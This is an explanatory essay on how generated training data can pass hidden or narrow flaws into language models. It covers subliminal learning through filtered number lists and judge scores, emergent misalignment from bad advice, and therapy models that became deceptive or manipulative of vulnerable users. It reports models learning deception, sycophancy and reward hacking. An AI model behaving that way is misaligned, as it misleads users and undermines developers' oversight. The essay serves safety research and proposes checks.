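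Developers need to count rare behaviour directly. If 1% of lines contain a joke, a developer needs to read about 300 lines to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Human conversations provide a baseline for these counts, and adding them to the training data can restore replies that the model has stopped producing. If 100 lines in each 1,000-line batch come from people who joke in 1% of their lines, the next model trains on one joke per round on average, even if the current model never jokes.

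### Hidden traits in harmless text

A quality filter can't remove a trait that neither people nor models can detect in the text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In a prompt, they told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. They then had the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a program deleted every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They used SFT to train another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the prompt about the animal.

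Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was up to 50.4%. The figure reached 97.9% when a system message introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. It never exceeded 20% when the model was trained with Qwen's usual system message and tested with a different one or none.

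Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training every parameter, though in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters.

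Part of the hidden signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Conversations contain far more such patterns than lists of numbers do, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that people and judge models find little or no trace of the trait in such data.

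### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters. Their explanation is that each parameter has the same function in two copies of a model. A training step that brings the numbers the student generates closer to the teacher's therefore tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer too.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition by training many students with different settings. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. The table's last column gives the typical increase in those cases.

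| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is not strictly necessary, but the effect is far stronger with it.

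Training a model on its own text meets this condition perfectly, but if the text is unaltered, the model has no new trait to acquire. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 that Ethan, the brewery worker, grew up in Oregon. SFT raises Oregon's score by 0.8 in the 20% of samples that contain it and lowers the score by 0.2 in the other 80%. The changes cancel out, since 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The model changes only through chance variation in the samples, as with the jokes.

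This balance no longer holds when an altered copy of the model writes the text. For example, a developer might tell the model to be agreeable while it generates conversations, then leave that instruction out of the training data. Or an earlier round of training may have given the copy a flaw, which then passes to a fresh copy of the original model trained on its text. In both cases, deleting the lines that visibly show the trait may not keep the trained model from learning it.

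In the persona study, Gemma and Mistral don't share a starting point with Llama, so hidden transfer from their lines was probably weak.

### Traits in labels and scores

PPO trains a model on its own replies, but the model that scores them can be flawed too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student models started from the same original model and trained on harmless requests. Some imitated the teacher's answers after a filter removed any harmful ones. Others wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then gave coherent but harmful responses about medicine and sport.

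| Training | On varied everyday requests | On maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's answers with its full token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student's own answers with the teacher's probabilities | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. Writing its own text therefore did not protect the student from a flawed teacher. In a test on another model, removing the student's harmful answers during training made no difference. The result also shows that Llama 3.1 can inherit hidden traits, although Nief and colleagues did not see it inherit animal preferences.

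A PPO reward contains much less information than a probability for every token. Kim and Choi tested a setup closer to PPO, using GRPO to train students with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a judge's scores alone. The students wrote invented words or numbers, and the judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals' names by only about 7% and rarely affected what the student said. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also shifted students' preferences in 7 of 12 settings, though sometimes in the opposite direction.

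Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was larger. The judge in the persona study was much larger than the policy and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the risk of transfer was probably small there. It would be greater for a developer who uses a copy of the policy as the judge.

The nearest evidence for KTO comes from DPO. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model, prompted to have an undesirable trait, helped select 25,000 pairs of replies from 740,000. DPO on the selected pairs made the trained model more sycophantic or misaligned, depending on the trait, than DPO on randomly selected pairs. KTO's labels could carry a judge's preferences in the same way, but this is an inference.

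To check for hidden traits, a developer can train a second copy of the model on text from an unaltered model and compare how both copies answer questions unrelated to the training data. The tests should include the exact system message used in training, because Nief and colleagues' student models often seemed normal without it. The study of preference data also presents a method for searching for a prompt that would explain the dataset. It recovered prompts that reflected the hidden traits, so developers could use it to check a dataset before training.

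### Narrow flaws that spread

A visible flaw in the training data can also affect behaviour far from the training topic, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained on insecure code went on to express extreme political views. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar results for GPT-4o trained on bad advice in a single field, but not for good advice. The damage depended on the share of bad examples. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

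Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more easily between topics than between types of task. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write harmful summaries. So if a simulated therapist has a bad habit, the first places to look for its spread are tutoring and other kinds of advice.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether training on flawed conversations affects a model's honesty in unrelated tasks, and compared SFT with KTO. Llama 3.1 8B played a therapist, and gpt-4o-mini played users who rated its replies. Some users were biased, such as a recovering alcoholic who wanted to start drinking again. SFT used the 10,000 best-rated conversations, and KTO also used the 10,000 worst-rated ones as bad examples. The researchers then measured how often the model was deceptive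 in a test unrelated to therapy.

| Share of biased users | Deception after SFT | Deception after KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

The original model's rate was 26.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% biased users are enough to make the model noticeably more deceptive, but the table is weak evidence for this. The percentages imply fewer than 200 test questions, so a difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points. Only the increase after SFT with all users biased is close to two standard errors. The two results for 0% biased users are also identical in every subcategory, which suggests one is a copy of the other.

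On another honesty test, the score fell by 2.9 points with SFT and 6.6 with KTO when 5% of users were biased. Together, the results don't show that either method is safer. KTO's bad examples could help if they included the flawed conversations, but here the biased users had often rated those conversations highly.

A little bad data can matter in ordinary SFT too. When Hu and colleagues added 1% bad medical advice to a general dataset, a Qwen model's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama's by 8%. Llama's deception rate rose and fell as the share of bad data increased. It was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

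None of these experiments used PPO, but if a judge accepts a flaw and PPO reinforces it as a result, that flaw could spread too. Askin and colleagues cite indirect evidence from a production training system in which a model had learned to hack its rewards. Filtering out the hacking episodes did not prevent misalignment in a model trained on the remaining data.

Ability tests can miss this harm. Hu and colleagues' models stayed about as good at maths and programming when 5% to 20% bad medical advice was mixed into their training data. Developers also need held-out tests of honesty and harmful advice, run before and after training, with several topics for each type of task. The damage is often easy to repair. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any topic and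 task restored a misaligned model. However, ordinary safety examples had little effect on the therapy models that learned to manipulate vulnerable users, so developers need to repeat the tests after a repair.

### Stereotypes in generated personas

Bias can enter through the personas, before any dialogue is generated. For the persona study, gpt-4o-mini wrote patient descriptions that include symptoms, distorted beliefs, demographic details and ways of coping. If gpt-4o-mini usually makes grieving patients elderly widows, a policy trained on those personas will have few examples of playing a grieving young man. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that generated personas can reinforce stereotypes, especially about marginalised groups, and oversimplify complex conditions. They did not measure how often this happened in their own data.

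The models that generate the dialogue add faults of their own. Their training as assistants makes them excessively cheerful, and they can also sound too educated. Abdulhai and colleagues cite simulated high-school students who suddenly reason or talk like postgraduate researchers.

SFT copies these faults along with everything else. KTO and PPO can reduce the cheerfulness, because a judge can mark down a cheerful line from a depressed patient. PPO's much higher consistency in therapy suggests that it did. Neither method can correct a stereotype in the persona, because the judge scores each line against the persona, and a patient who acts out the cliché in every line gets a perfect score. PPO may therefore exaggerate the stereotype, while a less consistent SFT model would sometimes depart from it. No study has tested this for the three methods.

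To check whether the personas are skewed, a developer can count how often each condition occurs with each age group, gender and occupation, and compare the counts with clinical statistics. To test the trained model, the developer can change one demographic detail in a persona, generate a few hundred replies to the same questions, and look for differences in mood, vocabulary or willingness to accept advice. Clinicians and people from the group portrayed should also read some of the conversations, since a judge model may have learned the same stereotype. Profiles written by people with the condition would be a better starting point, even if models write all the dialogue.
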